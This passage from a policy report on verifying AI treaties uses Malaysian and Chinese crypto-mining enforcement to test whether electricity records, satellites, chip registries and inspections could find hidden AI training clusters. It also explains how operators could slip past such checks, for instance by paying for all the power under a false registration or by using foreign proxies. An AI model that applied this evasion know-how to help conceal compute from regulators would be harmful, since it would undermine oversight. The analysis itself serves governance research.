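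The average mine was small. Losses averaged about RM330,000 per premises, which at an illustrative price of RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour would pay for 660 MWh, or a steady 75 kW for a year. Malaysia therefore found thousands of sites at about the scale where Koopmanschap and Barten see no distinguishing power signature.

The Malaysian method exposed the miners because they stole electricity, which left a gap between the transformer's meter and the customers' meters. It would also catch an operator who bypassed the meter to keep a data centre's consumption out of the records. It would miss a hidden AI cluster whose operator registered the site as a cold store and paid for all the electricity, because the meters would show no gap and the utility would have no loss to investigate.

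The authorities could look for theft, but they still did not stop the mining. In May 2026, a deputy minister said it was still costing the country an estimated RM700 million a year (Malay Mail, 2026). The losses uncovered between 2020 and August 2025 averaged about RM800 million a year. Some of the mines were in homes, and the deputy minister warned owners that they could be held responsible for what their tenants did. An AI regulator could use the same kind of liability to give landlords a reason to check what is drawing power in their buildings.

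China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021, when it had about half of the world total. Cambridge researchers who track where mining takes place recorded China's share as zero in July and August. But Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* reports that it was 21.11% by January 2022, second only to the United States.

The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that their method had missed some miners than that so many had stopped and restarted within months, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners seem to have hidden their locations behind foreign proxies until they felt safe. These intermediary servers make an internet connection appear to come from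 another country. Anyone relying on the July figure would have concluded that the ban had worked.

Bitcoin mining used very roughly 10 to 15 GW worldwide at the time, so a fifth of it would have been 2 to 3 GW, more than ten times the power used for computing at Horinger. This mining took place in a country whose government owns the main electricity companies, yet the state's access to their records was evidently not enough to make the ban effective within seven months. This does not show that searching the records would have failed, since some local officials may have chosen not to look.

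Hiding AI training should be harder than hiding a cryptocurrency mine of the same total size. Mining machines work independently, so their owner can spread them over hundreds of buildings, while the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. Inference is closer to mining, because separate clusters can answer separate requests. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication could remove much of the difference between training and mining.

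### What treaty proposals expect from these records

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI treaties or for verifying them. Seven call for a registry of where chips are, and six would track chip production. Six include satellite images and five include monitoring of electricity use as ways to find hidden sites. Two of the eight include no measures for finding hidden sites, so they would depend on complete declarations or on tracking chips.

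Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding plan of the group, a coalition led by the United States and China, whose intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips. They would use electricity monitoring alongside supply-chain records, mandatory reports, open sources, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site that its owner may not have declared. Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept at a monitored site.

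Electricity records alone could not enforce that limit. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kW, a sixth of the load that Koopmanschap and Barten already consider indistinguishable from that of an ordinary business. But once somebody has found a cluster, the low limit simplifies an inspector's job. Having the chips there would be a violation whatever they were doing, so the inspector would not have to reconstruct a training run from power readings.

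The other proposals differ in how much they rely on utilities. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes electricity monitoring alongside satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements and, on Koopmanschap and Barten's reading, do not include electricity monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. Experience with miners supports their caution about relying on any one of these sources.

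Each source's usefulness depends on who is hiding the site. If a company is hiding it from its own government, the government can order utilities, landlords and customs officers to help, as Malaysia's did. A treaty body could then receive the results without running the search itself.

A government hiding a data centre can withhold or alter the records of any utility it controls and keep aircraft out of its airspace. Satellites can observe the site without the government's permission, so they become the main physical check, though they work less well for smaller sites. Foreign sales and customs records can also help, but only if the chips were imported. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, the case where this problem is most serious.

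A verifier can use one source to test another. Suppose satellite images show enough cooling equipment for 40 MW beside a building registered as a warehouse. The treaty body could ask the host government for the building's meter readings. A refusal, or bills for only 3 MW, would give the body specific grounds for a challenge inspection. The inspection could go ahead only if the treaty gave inspectors a right of entry and the government honoured it.

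The search also gets easier if the treaty controls new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, verifiers have to find only the chips that were already hidden when the treaty began. That stock would shrink as equipment failed or became obsolete, and Berkeley Lab assumes that AI servers stay in service for about five years. But over the same period, better algorithms would reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model, so a hidden cluster too small to matter in the first year might be large enough to train one by the fifth.
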